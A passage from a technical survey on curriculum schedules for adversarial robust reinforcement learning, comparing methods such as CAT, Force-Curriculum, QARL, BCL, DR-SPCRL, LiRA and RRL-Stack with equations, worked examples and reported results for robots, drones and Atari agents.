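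The protagonist may also forget how to handle weak disturbances as the budget rises. An optimal adversary often uses its full cap at every step, so late in training the protagonist may rarely experience weak disturbances or periods without any. Cai, Liu and Song (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, guard against forgetting when they train classifiers. At each attack strength, they count the test examples that the model classifies correctly under every attack up to that strength. If the count has not improved for ten rounds, they restore the best version of the model and raise the strength. A robot's designer could similarly test a policy at zero, half and full budget before each increase.

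The last premise can fail if the ramp reaches the target budget too late for the protagonist to adapt, or never reaches it. Even a long final stage can't help if no policy can withstand the adversary at the target budget, as in the capped system at $W=0.92$.

### Ramps on a fixed timetable

Sheng and colleagues published a method for reinforcement learning in 2022 that is also called Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT). It raises the adversary's limit linearly. Reddi and colleagues reimplemented it for training runs of 200 iterations. The limit $F_i$ at iteration $i$ is zero until iteration 40 and reaches its full value at iteration 160:

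$$F_i=F_{\max}\cdot\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\frac{i-40}{120}\right)\right).$$

At iteration 100, the limit is $60/120$, or half, of its full value. Each player trains for five episodes per iteration, so the protagonist has 200 episodes without disturbances, 600 during the ramp and 200 at full strength. Reddi and colleagues chose the start and end of the ramp because they worked well in practice, based partly on earlier experiments with manual curricula.

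The CAT adversary uses gradient descent at each step to search for a harmful disturbance to the protagonist's own actions, rather than using a learned policy. The paper's other adversaries mostly push the robot from outside, so comparing CAT with them doesn't isolate the effect of the budget schedule.

A linear ramp can raise the difficulty of the task unevenly. In the capped system with a full limit of $W=0.9$, $W$ reaches 0.75 at iteration 140, when the required gain is 0.4. At iteration 160, $W$ reaches 0.9 and the required gain is 1. The protagonist has to raise its gain by 0.3 in the first 100 iterations of the ramp and by 0.6 in the last 20, and $W$ keeps rising on schedule even if the protagonist falls behind.

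Timetables also appear in training without an adversary. In *A Hierarchical Framework for Humanoid Locomotion with Supernumerary Limbs* (2025), a humanoid learns to walk with extra robotic arms. The arms' payload rises in stages over 500 million training steps, from almost nothing to a range of 19 to 30 kg, so that the load does not overwhelm the policy early on.

### A drone trained on increasingly false observations

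*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) raises the attack's budget on a preset schedule while training a simulated drone that must reach a destination and avoid moving obstacles. The attack changes what the drone observes, such as its position relative to an obstacle, and applies no force. At each stage, a gradient-based algorithm rather than a learned adversary uses the policy's loss to find a harmful false observation within a radius $\varepsilon$ of the true one.

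The researchers started from the policy with an adversary share of 0.1, chosen from those trained by the action-robust approach of Tessler and colleagues. They then raised $\varepsilon$ from 2.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.25, giving 13 stages. The whole process took 2.35 hours on one computer.

To limit forgetting, they monitored the critic, a network that estimates the future return from each state and action. Its temporal-difference error is the gap between its estimate at one step and the reward plus its discounted estimate at the next. At each stage, they froze the previous critic and trained the new one so that its errors under the stronger attack were distributed similarly to the old critic's. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which for two samples of equal size is the average absolute gap between their sorted values. In tests with attack strengths from 1.0 to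 5.0, the adapted policy scored consistently lower on their measure of forgetting than the policy it started from. Because this measure tracks changes in the critic's errors, it could miss some ways in which a policy flies worse.

Although the ramp continued to 5.0, the researchers kept the policy from the 4.0 stage, which had the lowest median number of conflicts with obstacles and the most consistent results. The policies from the 3.0 and 5.0 stages had similar average rewards, so the choice depended mainly on reliability.

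They then tested the adapted policy on satellite-navigation spoofing, in which false signals shift the drone's estimate of its own position. Under a constant shift, the drone completed 99% to 100% of its missions, compared with 20% to 24% for the best of the other robust methods. A policy with no robust training did better than several of those methods but much worse than the adapted policy. A mission counted as complete if the drone reached its destination within 500 steps, so these figures don't measure collisions. When the false signals made obstacles seem further away, the adapted policy's median mission took up to 22% fewer steps than that of the best other robust method.

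No competing method used the same training procedure with $\varepsilon$ fixed at 4.0, so the results show that the complete method transferred well to a new kind of attack, but not how much of the benefit came from the ramp. Panda and colleagues did compare step sizes, and steps of 0.25 gave higher and steadier rewards than steps of 1.0 or 2.0. They attribute the worse results with larger steps to abrupt changes in the critic's errors, which push the critic towards overly conservative solutions. But larger steps also mean fewer stages, so if every stage had the same number of episodes, the policies trained with larger steps received less training.

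### Force-Curriculum

A performance gate lets the protagonist's progress set the pace. Reddi and colleagues built a method of this kind, Force-Curriculum, for comparison with their main method. It draws force limits from a gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers. With shape $k$ and rate $b$, the distribution has a mean of $k/b$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}/b$. Each iteration has four steps:

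1. Draw several force limits from the current distribution.
2. For each limit $f$, run both players and train the adversary. Clip every component of its push to lie between $-f$ and $f$.
3. Run both players again with the same limits and train the protagonist.
4. Estimate the protagonist's return from test episodes and update the distribution.

For example, if the adversary chooses a push of $(0.8,-0.2)$ and the limit is 0.3, the robot receives $(0.3,-0.2)$. Clipping shrinks this push and changes its direction by about 20 degrees. Both policies also receive the limit as an input, so anyone who deploys the protagonist has to supply a value. The target budget is the natural choice if the robot should be ready for pushes of that strength.

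The update in step 4 solves a constrained optimisation problem. Let $p$ be the new distribution of force limits, $p_{\text{old}}$ the current one and $q$ the target, which is concentrated near full force. The problem is

$$\min_{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{f\sim p}[J(f)]\ge\xi,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{old}})\le\delta.$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $J(f)$ is the protagonist's return under limit $f$. The rule moves the distribution as close to full force as it can while keeping the average return above the threshold $\xi$ and the change in the distribution below $\delta$. Reddi and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.5.

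The test episodes use limits drawn from the old distribution, but the return constraint applies to the new one. The method therefore weights each episode by $p(f)/p_{\text{old}}(f)$. If a limit is twice as likely under the new distribution, an episode with that limit counts twice.

On Hopper, $\xi$ is 5 and full force is 1.0. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate is fixed at 50 and the current shape is 15, so the average limit is 0.30. With $\delta=0.5$, the shape can rise to at most 19.15, for an average limit of 0.38. If the current average return is 12, the result depends on how quickly the return falls as the force increases:

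- If it falls by 6 for every extra 0.1 of force, the average return at 0.38 would be about 7. This is above the threshold, so the distribution moves the full distance.
- If it falls by 10 for every extra 0.1, the return at 0.38 would be below 4. The average limit then rises only to 0.37, where the return is exactly 5.

If the average return is below 5, the adversary does not get stronger. In the Hopper training run that Reddi and colleagues plotted, the force limit rose while the return was above 5 and stayed the same or fell while it was below.

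They describe a return below 5 on Hopper as catastrophically poor, so this gate guards against collapse but doesn't require the protagonist to hop well. They set a separate threshold for each type of task, from 1 for the two-link pendulum to 2,000 for the four-legged robot in the maze. Using a performance gate therefore means choosing a threshold instead of a timetable.

The distributions that Force-Curriculum used are less clear. The paper lists a rate of 1,000 and a shape that falls from 50 to 1 for both this method and the main one. The average would then fall from 0.05 to 0.001, which suits the main method, but Force-Curriculum's force limit should rise.

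Automatic pacing is not guaranteed to help either. The rule adapts self-paced reinforcement learning, an earlier method that moves the training tasks towards a target distribution as the learner improves. Song used that method to choose obstacle courses and motor failures, and the resulting policies failed more often than plainly trained ones on four of the five tasks in the table above.

### Raising rationality instead of force

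The main method of Reddi and colleagues, Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), keeps the force cap at its full value and gradually makes the adversary more rational. To do this, it adds entropy to the game. The entropy $\mathcal H$ of a policy is high when the policy spreads its choices evenly and low when it nearly always makes the same one. The objective becomes

$$\max_\mu\min_\nu\; J(\mu,\nu)+T_\mu\,\mathcal H(\mu)-T_\nu\,\mathcal H(\nu),$$

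where the temperatures $T_\mu$ and $T_\nu$ set the value of randomness to the protagonist and the adversary.

The solution is a quantal response equilibrium, a version of the Nash equilibrium for players who make mistakes. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives a general definition. Each player responds to the other's policy by choosing better actions more often than worse ones, but gives every action some chance. In QARL, the adversary's response is

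$$\nu(a\mid s)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{J(s,a)}{T_\nu}\right),$$

where $J(s,a)$ is the protagonist's expected return if the adversary chooses push $a$ in state $s$.

Suppose the adversary can push left or right with the same force. The protagonist gets a return of 10 if the push is to the left and 4 if it is to the right.

| Temperature $T_\nu$ | Chance of the more damaging push | Average return |
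|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52% | 6.85 |
| 6 | 73% | 5.61 |
| 2 | 95% | 4.28 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 4.01 |

A very high temperature makes the adversary push at random, and a temperature near zero makes it nearly always choose the most damaging push. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that players at a fixed temperature converge to the Nash equilibrium of a different game, one that gives them a bonus for acting randomly. To train for the original game, QARL therefore has to lower the adversary's temperature almost to zero.

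QARL uses the same constrained optimisation as Force-Curriculum, applied to a distribution of temperatures. The average temperature starts at 0.05, with a target of 0.001. The exact formula is too hard to compute because the robot's pushes are continuous, so QARL approximates it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that already rewards entropy. The protagonist's temperature follows SAC's usual adjustment rule.

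The effect of a temperature depends on the scale of the returns. At a temperature of 0.05, an adversary chooses one push about 2.7 times as often as another if the first lowers the return by 0.05 more. If the difference is 1, it almost never chooses the milder push. An adversary at the starting temperature may therefore be nearly random on one task and already quite rational on another where its pushes lower the protagonist's return more.

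Early in training, a force ramp gives the protagonist weak pushes that may be well aimed, so it can learn when it is vulnerable before a mistake has serious consequences. A rationality ramp instead starts with badly aimed pushes that can be as strong as the final ones, so the protagonist meets large forces early but seldom at the worst moment. Random pushes also largely cancel each other out, as in the earlier example of the 10 kg robot.

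A rationality ramp therefore works only if the untrained protagonist can learn under random pushes at the full cap. Sometimes it can't. In an experiment by Long and colleagues, training collapsed under random forces at full strength. In that case, a designer could raise the force first and the adversary's rationality afterwards. Reddi and colleagues preferred to control rationality because its effect follows from the theory of the game, whereas they called Force-Curriculum heuristic. QARL's policies also scored higher than those from CAT and Force-Curriculum.

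QARL's step limit $\delta$ can be too small or too large. With $\delta=0.5$, the first update can lower the average temperature from 0.05 to about 0.043, and reaching the target takes at least a dozen updates. Reddi and colleagues trained policies with several values of $\delta$ on three tasks and tested them with altered physics. Intermediate values generally gave the most robust policies. When $\delta$ was too small, the temperature fell so slowly that the adversary was still not rational at the end of training. Too large a value changed the adversary's behaviour too abruptly for the protagonist to adapt, so the protagonist's return dropped and the performance gate stopped the curriculum from progressing. In either case, the protagonist can get too little training against the target adversary. They report that some initial tuning was enough to find one value that worked on all their tasks.

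Later researchers have reused the method. In *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the protagonist is a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot and the adversary is a moving obstacle. The obstacle moves almost at random at first and becomes more rational as long as the robot's performance stays above a threshold. *UACER* (2025) builds on QARL and uses CAT and RARL as baselines.

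### Skipping stages

A curriculum can also test the protagonist at higher budgets and skip those it can already handle. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, developed such a method for policies that play Atari games while an attack alters the pixels they receive as observations. The budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and it rises in steps of 1/255 of the full brightness range. As in the drone study, an algorithm computes the attack from gradients, without a learned adversary.

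Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum Learning (BCL) works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that already withstands a small budget, here 3/255.
2. Train up to $K$ copies of the best policy so far at the next budget.
3. Keep the copy with the best score and discard the rest.
4. Test it at higher budgets, and continue from the lowest one that it can't withstand.

The score in step 3 adds the return without attacks to the average of the returns at the current and previous budgets. It therefore penalises policies that lose performance without attacks or at the previous budget. Wu and Vorobeychik considered the return without attacks crucial because policies that kept it high were more stable in later stages.

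The table compares two versions of BCL against training at a single fixed budget and against a plain ramp, which trains one copy per level and never skips a level. It shows the return under the strongest attack tested in each game. Returns in Pong range from −21 to 21.

| Game and attack | Fixed budget | Plain ramp | BCL, every level | BCL, with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 25/255 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 20.9 |
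| Freeway, 20/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 20.8 |
| BankHeist, 15/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 250.5 | 586.5 |

Training at a fixed budget failed even though it started from a policy that could already play the game, so a strong attack can defeat even a trained policy. The plain ramp also failed, so raising the budget gradually was not enough in these games. The ramp's final policies were so poor that Wu and Vorobeychik instead reported its best policy from any stage.

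The comparison doesn't show which part of BCL caused the difference in results. BCL used more computation because it trained several copies per level. It also started from a somewhat robust policy, while the plain ramp in the table started from an ordinary one. On a fourth game, RoadRunner, a plain ramp that started from a robust policy and used a different training loss scored 6,350 under the strongest attack, about the same as the 6,335 for BCL without skipping.

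Skipping reduced the total number of training phases across the four games from 213 to about 105. The drop was largest on Pong, from 66 to 19.3, and smallest on BankHeist, from 60 to 41.7. On BankHeist, the policy trained with skipping did better at 15/255 but worse at 10/255, returning 664 compared with 988.5. Wu and Vorobeychik suggest that skipping may stop a policy from fitting too closely to weak attacks. This could explain the weaker result at 10/255, although each figure comes from the median of only three runs.

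Training with a different algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), was stable enough to need only one copy per level. A curriculum wasn't always necessary. On the game FruitBot, training at a fixed budget also made policies much more robust to attacks of up to 20/255, and BCL with skipping needed only two or three training runs to reach that level.

These results may not apply to forces. Altering pixels doesn't change the game, so the same winning moves remain available. With a force budget, however, a policy may fail at some levels because no policy could withstand them, and training more copies at those levels would waste time.

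A problem that could affect any performance gate also appeared in FruitBot. The training attack sometimes became ineffective, and the policy's return under it was almost perfect although a stronger attack still succeeded. Wu and Vorobeychik stopped training at that point because continuing would have made the policy less robust. A protagonist can likewise pass a gate because a learned adversary is poorly trained. Before raising the force limit, a designer could freeze the protagonist and train a new adversary against it to check that the high return comes from the protagonist's skill.

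## Setting the budget from the measured cost of robustness

A performance gate lets the adversary grow stronger when the protagonist's return is high enough, but the return alone doesn't show how much the disturbances reduced it. A hopper that earns 12 under attack might earn 13 without the attack, or 40. Several methods estimate this reduction, or something close to it, during training. They strengthen the adversary where extra robustness lowers the return only slightly and hold it back where the drop is large.

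### The marginal cost of a larger uncertainty set

Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called DR-SPCRL for disturbances that change transition probabilities. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the probabilities $P$ of the next state must stay within a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\varepsilon$ of the nominal ones:

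$$\mathcal P_{s,a}(\varepsilon)=\{P : D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\hat P_{s,a})\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The radius $\varepsilon$ is the strength budget. If $V(s')$ is the worst-case return from the next state onwards, the worst-case return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}(\varepsilon)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}[V(s')].$$

Searching through every allowed set of probabilities is impractical for a robot with continuous states. However, a mathematical result called strong duality turns the search into one over a single positive number $\beta$, the dual variable (unrelated to the adversary's share of control in mixing and takeover):

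$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}(\varepsilon)}\mathbb E_{P}[V(s')]=\max_{\beta>0}\left\{-\beta\log\mathbb E_{\hat P}\!\left[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\right]-\beta\varepsilon\right\}.$$

The expectation on the right uses only the nominal probabilities, so the designer can estimate it from ordinary simulator runs.

Suppose a robot slips on 10% of its steps, and its future return is 10 if it stays upright and 0 if it slips. The expected return is 9. A radius of 0.0444 allows the chance of slipping to rise to 20%, which lowers the expected return to 8. The dual formula also gives 8, at the optimal $\beta=12.3$, without computing the altered probabilities.

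The best $\beta$ is also the rate at which the expected return falls as the radius $\varepsilon$ grows. The radius appears in the formula only in the term $-\beta\varepsilon$, so for a fixed $\beta$, raising it lowers the result by $\beta$ per unit. A larger radius also changes which $\beta$ is best, but near a maximum a small change in $\beta$ hardly affects the result (the envelope theorem). In the example, raising the radius by 0.01 lowers the expected return by about 0.12, which matches the predicted $12.3\times0.01$. The penalty on disturbances in the linear system played the same role for an energy budget.

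A larger radius affects every step of the episode, so these costs add up. Satheesh and colleagues showed that

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\varepsilon}=-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E[\beta^*],$$

where $\beta^*$ is the best dual variable and the average covers the states and actions that the protagonist meets under the worst-case probabilities. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front is 99.

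### The DR-SPCRL update and its resting point

DR-SPCRL adapts self-paced reinforcement learning, the method behind Force-Curriculum, but uses a single radius instead of a distribution of limits. At each stage, the new radius should maximise

$$V(\varepsilon)-\alpha(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_{\text{target}})^2$$

without moving too far from the current one. The first term favours a small radius, because the worst-case return falls as the radius grows. The second pulls the radius towards the target budget, and the pacing parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull. Setting the derivative to zero and taking one step towards the solution gives the update rule

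$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t-\kappa\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E[\beta]+2\alpha(\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{\text{target}})\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the step size. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the protagonist in the simulator and record what happens.
2. Train a second network, which estimates the best $\beta$ for each state and action, by maximising the dual formula. Satheesh and colleagues made five such updates per round.
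3. Compute the worst-case returns from the dual formula and use them to improve the protagonist with any standard algorithm.
4. Average $\beta$ over a batch of recorded steps, update the radius, and keep it between zero and the target.

For example, suppose the radius is 0.5, the target is 1, $\alpha=1$ and $\kappa=0.01$. If the average $\beta$ is 0.001, the marginal cost is about 0.1 and the pull towards the target is 1, so the radius rises by 0.009. If the average $\beta$ is 0.02, the marginal cost is about 2 and the radius falls by 0.01.

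The radius stops changing when the two terms in the update cancel, which happens at

$$\varepsilon_{\text{target}}-\varepsilon=\frac{\gamma\,\mathbb E[\beta]}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

The right side is positive whenever robustness has a cost, so the radius settles below the target. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha=1$ and an average $\beta$ of 0.001, the gap is about 0.05, so a target radius of 1 produces a radius of 0.95. If the average $\beta$ stays above about 0.02, the radius stays at zero. Satheesh and colleagues proved convergence bounds that contain a matching error, proportional to $\mathbb E[\beta]/\alpha$, which remains however long training continues.

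Force-Curriculum has no such gap because it treats the return as a constraint. Once the protagonist's return at full force is high enough, nothing keeps the limit lower. DR-SPCRL instead settles on a compromise between a high return and a small distance from the target.

Raising $\alpha$ to 10 would shrink the gap to 0.005, but the radius would then respond less to the cost of robustness. The right $\alpha$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward doubles $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 12.3 at every step, as in the slipping example, $\alpha$ would have to be about 12,000 to keep the gap at 0.05. The pacing parameter therefore determines the final budget as well as how fast the budget reaches it.

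### A worst case without an adversary

DR-SPCRL has no learned disturbance adversary. The dual formula gives the worst-case return directly, and the protagonist acts only in the unmodified simulator, so it never practises recovering from a disturbance.

A poorly trained adversary makes the worst case look milder than it is, while a poorly trained dual network makes it look more severe, because every value of $\beta$ in the dual formula gives a result at or below the true worst case. In the slipping example, $\beta=5$ gives 7.3 instead of 8.

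The missing adversary also affects the measured cost of robustness. The derivation averages $\beta$ over the states that the protagonist would visit under the worst-case probabilities, but the algorithm averages it over steps recorded in the nominal simulator. If the cost is highest in states that the protagonist reaches only after something goes wrong, the algorithm underestimates it.

Deterministic simulators pose a more basic problem. Satheesh and colleagues trained on Hopper and three other MuJoCo tasks, and used noise and altered physics only for testing. MuJoCo is deterministic, and a finite KL radius can't make an impossible outcome possible. The uncertainty set therefore contains only the nominal model, whatever its radius, and the exact dual variable is zero.

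The trained network only approximates this zero. If it comes close, each update removes a fixed share, $2\alpha\kappa$, of the remaining gap, so the radius in effect follows a preset schedule. The paper's plots show the radius rising smoothly towards the target. Satheesh and colleagues credit the pacing parameter and the limit on each step, but a dual variable near zero would produce the same rise.

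### LiRA and the loss of predictability

In LiRA, Kobayashi uses a learned adversary and hides the robot's action from it. LiRA measures the harm from disturbances by how much harder they make the robot's future to predict. The robot learns a model that predicts the next state and reward, and the adversary learns to make those predictions worse. At each step, the robot uses the model to compare possible action sequences and carries out the first action of the best one.

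Kobayashi trained two versions of the model. One knows the disturbance $d$ and the other doesn't. If the disturbance is weak, knowing it hardly improves the prediction. LiRA limits the difference between the two versions to a tolerance $\rho$:

$$\log p(s',r\mid s,a,d)-\log p(s',r\mid s,a)\le\rho.$$

With $\rho=1.5$, the value he used, the informed model's probability density at the actual outcome can be at most about 4.5 times the uninformed model's.

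A multiplier $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 enforces the limit. The training loss weights the uninformed model by $\lambda$ and the informed model by $1-\lambda$, and the adversary can influence only the informed model's part. A penalty also pushes the adversary towards weak random noise. If the difference exceeds $\rho$, $\lambda$ rises towards 1 and this penalty dominates, so the disturbances approach that noise. If the difference is below $\rho$, $\lambda$ falls and the disturbances become stronger. The multiplier can also depend on the state, which allows strong disturbances where the robot is stable and weak ones where it is close to falling.

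The designer still has to set the maximum disturbance, $d^{\max}$, by hand.

Kobayashi first tested LiRA on a simulated worm whose task is to move forward as fast as possible. The worm's policy controls four joints near the head, and the adversary moves two, three or four joints in the tail. He compared LiRA with training on weak noise and with training against an adversary at full strength. The score is the total return lost under one weak and two stronger kinds of disturbance, so values closer to zero are better.

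| Joints the adversary moves | Weak noise | Full adversary | LiRA | Average $\lambda$ in LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1044 | −994 | −689 | 0.47 |
| 3 | −768 | −759 | −553 | 0.63 |
| 4 | −556 | −394 | −360 | 0.69 |

LiRA had the best average score in all three settings. Policies trained on weak noise did well until the disturbances became large, and those trained at full strength were slow even under weak noise. The differences are not conclusive because the ranges Kobayashi reported around the averages overlap.

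With the same tolerance, $\lambda$ was higher when the adversary controlled more joints, so LiRA held back the more powerful adversary. But $\lambda$ varied widely between runs, with a spread of about 0.28 in each setting. During training, it usually dipped towards zero, rose, and then fell again, so after the first dip the worm faced weak disturbances before strong ones without any preset schedule. Kobayashi attributed the first dip to the untrained networks, because at that stage the adversary did little harm and the informed model had not yet learned to use its information about the disturbance.

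### A quadruped trained without a simulator

Kobayashi also trained a real four-legged robot entirely on data from the robot itself. The adversary fed virtual forces into the controller that makes the robot's body yield to pushes, so nothing touched the robot. The policy adjusted the robot's stride and stiffness. Training used 160 episodes and took 80 minutes by the robot's internal clock. Collecting the data took just under two hours of real time, and the whole experiment took more than six hours because the networks trained between episodes and the motors had to cool.

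The disturbances stayed close to weak noise for the first half of training, then grew stronger, but unevenly. Kobayashi suggested that their strength dropped whenever the robot entered an unfamiliar state, because $\lambda$ depended on the state in this experiment.

He tested the robot with periodic virtual forces of about 30 N and about 150 N, roughly the robot's weight. After 40 minutes of training, the robot tried to stay in place against the larger force and lost its balance. After 80 minutes, it softened its stance and walked in the direction of the push. It did the same when a person pulled it in four directions.

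The return under the larger force rose only 3%, from 682 to 703. The comparison is also between two stages of training, so some of the improvement may have come from additional training rather than from the stronger disturbances.

The hand-set maximum also matters for the robot's safety. While Kobayashi was debugging the system, an excessive disturbance tipped the robot over and damaged its frame. LiRA reduces the adversary's strength only after its networks have learned from harmful disturbances, which may be too late on a real robot. A designer who trains on hardware therefore needs a maximum that is safe from the first episode.

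Kobayashi found a different failure when he continued training to 240 episodes. The disturbances became more aggressive and the robot fell more often. The multiplier should have risen to weaken them, but it rose too slowly. He suspected the worst cases made up too small a share of the recorded data to influence it. Someone therefore still has to watch training and decide when to stop.

LiRA's limit applies to prediction, which is a proxy for lost return. A gust that makes the robot's path uncertain might do no harm in an open field, while a steady push towards a cliff is predictable but dangerous. Kobayashi proposed linking $\rho$ to an acceptable loss of control performance, but has not yet done so.

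### Attacks that preserve part of the return

Schott and colleagues define the acceptable loss in terms of the return itself. Let $Q^{\text{nom}}(s,a)$ be the best achievable return without an adversary after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ be the best achievable return against the strongest allowed attack. An attack $\xi$ is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it can still earn

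$$Q^{\xi}(s,a)\ge Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\left(Q^{\text{nom}}(s,a)-Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, not DR-SPCRL's pacing parameter. Every allowed attack qualifies when $\alpha=0$, and only attacks that do not lower the achievable return qualify when $\alpha=1$. If the protagonist could achieve a return of 100 without an adversary and 20 in the worst case, $\alpha=0.6$ means it must still be able to achieve at least 68 under the attack.

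The condition applies in every state, so the permitted strength can vary from state to state. On the narrow bridge, where a small disturbance can ruin the crossing, only weak attacks satisfy the condition.

The fraction also determines how much risk the protagonist learns to accept. Suppose crossing the bridge earns 10 without an adversary and 0 in the worst case, while a detour earns 8 and 3. If the attack leaves exactly the return the definition requires, the bridge is worth $10\alpha$ and the detour is worth $3+5\alpha$, so the protagonist should take the detour when $\alpha$ is below 0.6 and the bridge when it is above. In general, it should choose the safer option when that option's worst-case gain is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its loss without an adversary.

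The radius of the uncertainty set also matters. If the radius is so large that the worst attack reduces the return to the same minimum everywhere, the safer route has no advantage in the worst case. Schott and colleagues proved that the protagonist's best choices are then the same as without an adversary. The protagonist can learn to recover from disturbances, but it has no reason to avoid dangerous places.

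### Choosing the magnitude in each state

Schott and colleagues split each attack into a magnitude $\eta$ and a direction $A$. If $\omega$ is the quantity under attack, the attack changes it to

$$\omega+\eta A.$$

For example, if an adversary scales a robot's mass and friction, the direction $(+1,-1)$ with a magnitude of 0.1 makes the robot 10% heavier and lowers the ground friction by 10%. The method can take the direction from any existing attack method and adds a new way to choose the magnitude.

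Applying the definition exactly would require the best policy against every possible attack, which nobody can compute for a robot. The researchers instead measure returns with a reference policy, a copy of the protagonist that lags behind it. After each training cycle, the reference moves a tenth of the way towards the protagonist:

$$\tilde\theta\leftarrow 0.9\,\tilde\theta+0.1\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the weights of the two networks. The lag gives the return estimates time to catch up with the policy they describe.

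Two critics estimate the reference policy's returns. One covers attacks whose magnitude stays constant for the rest of the episode, and the other covers a current attack of magnitude $\eta$ followed by reward-preserving ones. At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Use the first critic to estimate the return with no attack and with constant attacks at the full radius, and calculate the minimum return that the attack must leave.
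2. Use the second critic to estimate the return for 40 magnitudes, starting at the full radius, with each one three-quarters of the one before.
3. Find $\eta^*$, the largest of these magnitudes that leaves at least the minimum return.
4. Draw the actual magnitude at random from an exponential distribution, with 99% of draws below $\eta^*$.
5. Attack with this magnitude in the chosen direction, and record the result.

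After a batch of steps, the algorithm improves the protagonist, then updates both critics and the reference policy. Because the protagonist chose the recorded actions, the algorithm updates the critics with more weight on actions that the reference policy would have been more likely to take.

Suppose the full radius is 0.3 and the attack must leave a return of at least 68. The second critic estimates a return of 55 for a magnitude of 0.3, 62 for 0.225 and 70 for 0.169, so the algorithm sets $\eta^*$ to 0.169. It then draws magnitudes from an exponential distribution with 99% of its draws below $\eta^*$. The mean of this distribution is 22% of $\eta^*$, or about 0.037, so most attacks are much weaker than the definition allows. Schott and colleagues accept this because the critics need examples at many magnitudes, and they suggest lowering $\alpha$ to compensate. They also let a few draws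 exceed the full radius, up to a second limit, because occasional very strong attacks helped in training.

The estimates have to stay accurate as the protagonist changes. Schott and colleagues warn that outdated critics can make the attacks vanish or jump to the full radius, and the protagonist may then forget what it has learned. The guarantee is also weaker than the definition suggests, because it is based on the critics' estimate of the reward the reference policy can earn, not on the reward the best policy could earn.

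The algorithm has been written out for changes in the physics, but so far it has been tested only with attacks on the protagonist's observations. An adversary that pushes a robot may be harder to regulate this way, because a single shove can affect the robot's motion long after the critic has chosen a milder next attack.

### RRL-Stack and the oracle

Another way to keep the task solvable is to reward the adversary for leaving a solution. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, call their version RRL-Stack. The adversary creates a training environment and tries to maximise

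$$-w\,J_{\text{protagonist}}+(1-w)\,J_{\text{oracle}},$$

where $J_{\text{protagonist}}$ is the protagonist's return and $J_{\text{oracle}}$ is the best return that any policy could earn in the same environment. To estimate the best return, the researchers train a second policy, the oracle, in each environment the adversary creates.

Suppose the adversary can choose either an impossible environment, in which both policies earn 0, or a hard one, in which the protagonist earns 2 and the oracle earns 10. With $w=1$, it is an ordinary adversary and chooses the impossible environment. With $w=0.5$, it scores 0 for the impossible environment and 4 for the hard one, so it chooses the hard one, as it does here for any $w$ below 0.83. As the protagonist improves, the difference between its return and the oracle's shrinks, and the adversary has to find harder environments to keep its score up.

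The protagonist's updates also account for how the adversary will respond. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other reacts. It suits robust control because the designer fixes the policy before the robot encounters disturbances. But the calculation requires second derivatives, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of network weights.

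The designer can fix $w$ or let an algorithm adjust it during training to balance the adversary's two goals. Kobayashi mainly objects to the extra data, since every round includes episodes for the oracle as well as the protagonist. Collecting this data is practical in a simulator but difficult on a real robot.

### REFORMA and adaptive action perturbations

*REFORMA* (Hsu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) considers drones that fly through wind and other disturbances of unknown strength. Its method trains for a range of strengths instead of looking for one suitable budget, and lets the drone infer its conditions in flight. *Robust Control via Adversarial Training* (Hsu and Pajic) describes the two stages of training. In the first, the protagonist trains against an adversary that blends its own actions into the drone's commands, as in the mixing method of Tessler and colleagues, and an encoder summarises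 the conditions. In the second, an adaptation module learns to infer this summary from recent states and actions. In flight, the protagonist receives the inferred summary along with the current state and the previous disturbed action.

A policy with information about its current conditions can act cautiously only when necessary. REFORMA estimates these conditions in flight, whereas a Force-Curriculum policy needs someone to supply the force limit. REFORMA's estimate depends on the range of conditions used in training and may be wrong outside that range.

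Liu and colleagues developed a simpler method, Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (A2P), which also uses mixing. The adversary's share $m$ of each command changes during training according to the distance $d$ between the two players' actions. If $\bar d$ is the moving average of earlier distances, the update is

$$m\leftarrow m+c\,\operatorname{sgn}(\bar d-d)\,\sigma(|\bar d-d|),$$

where $c$ is a preset step size and $\sigma$ scales the step according to the size of the difference. The share stays between 0 and 1.

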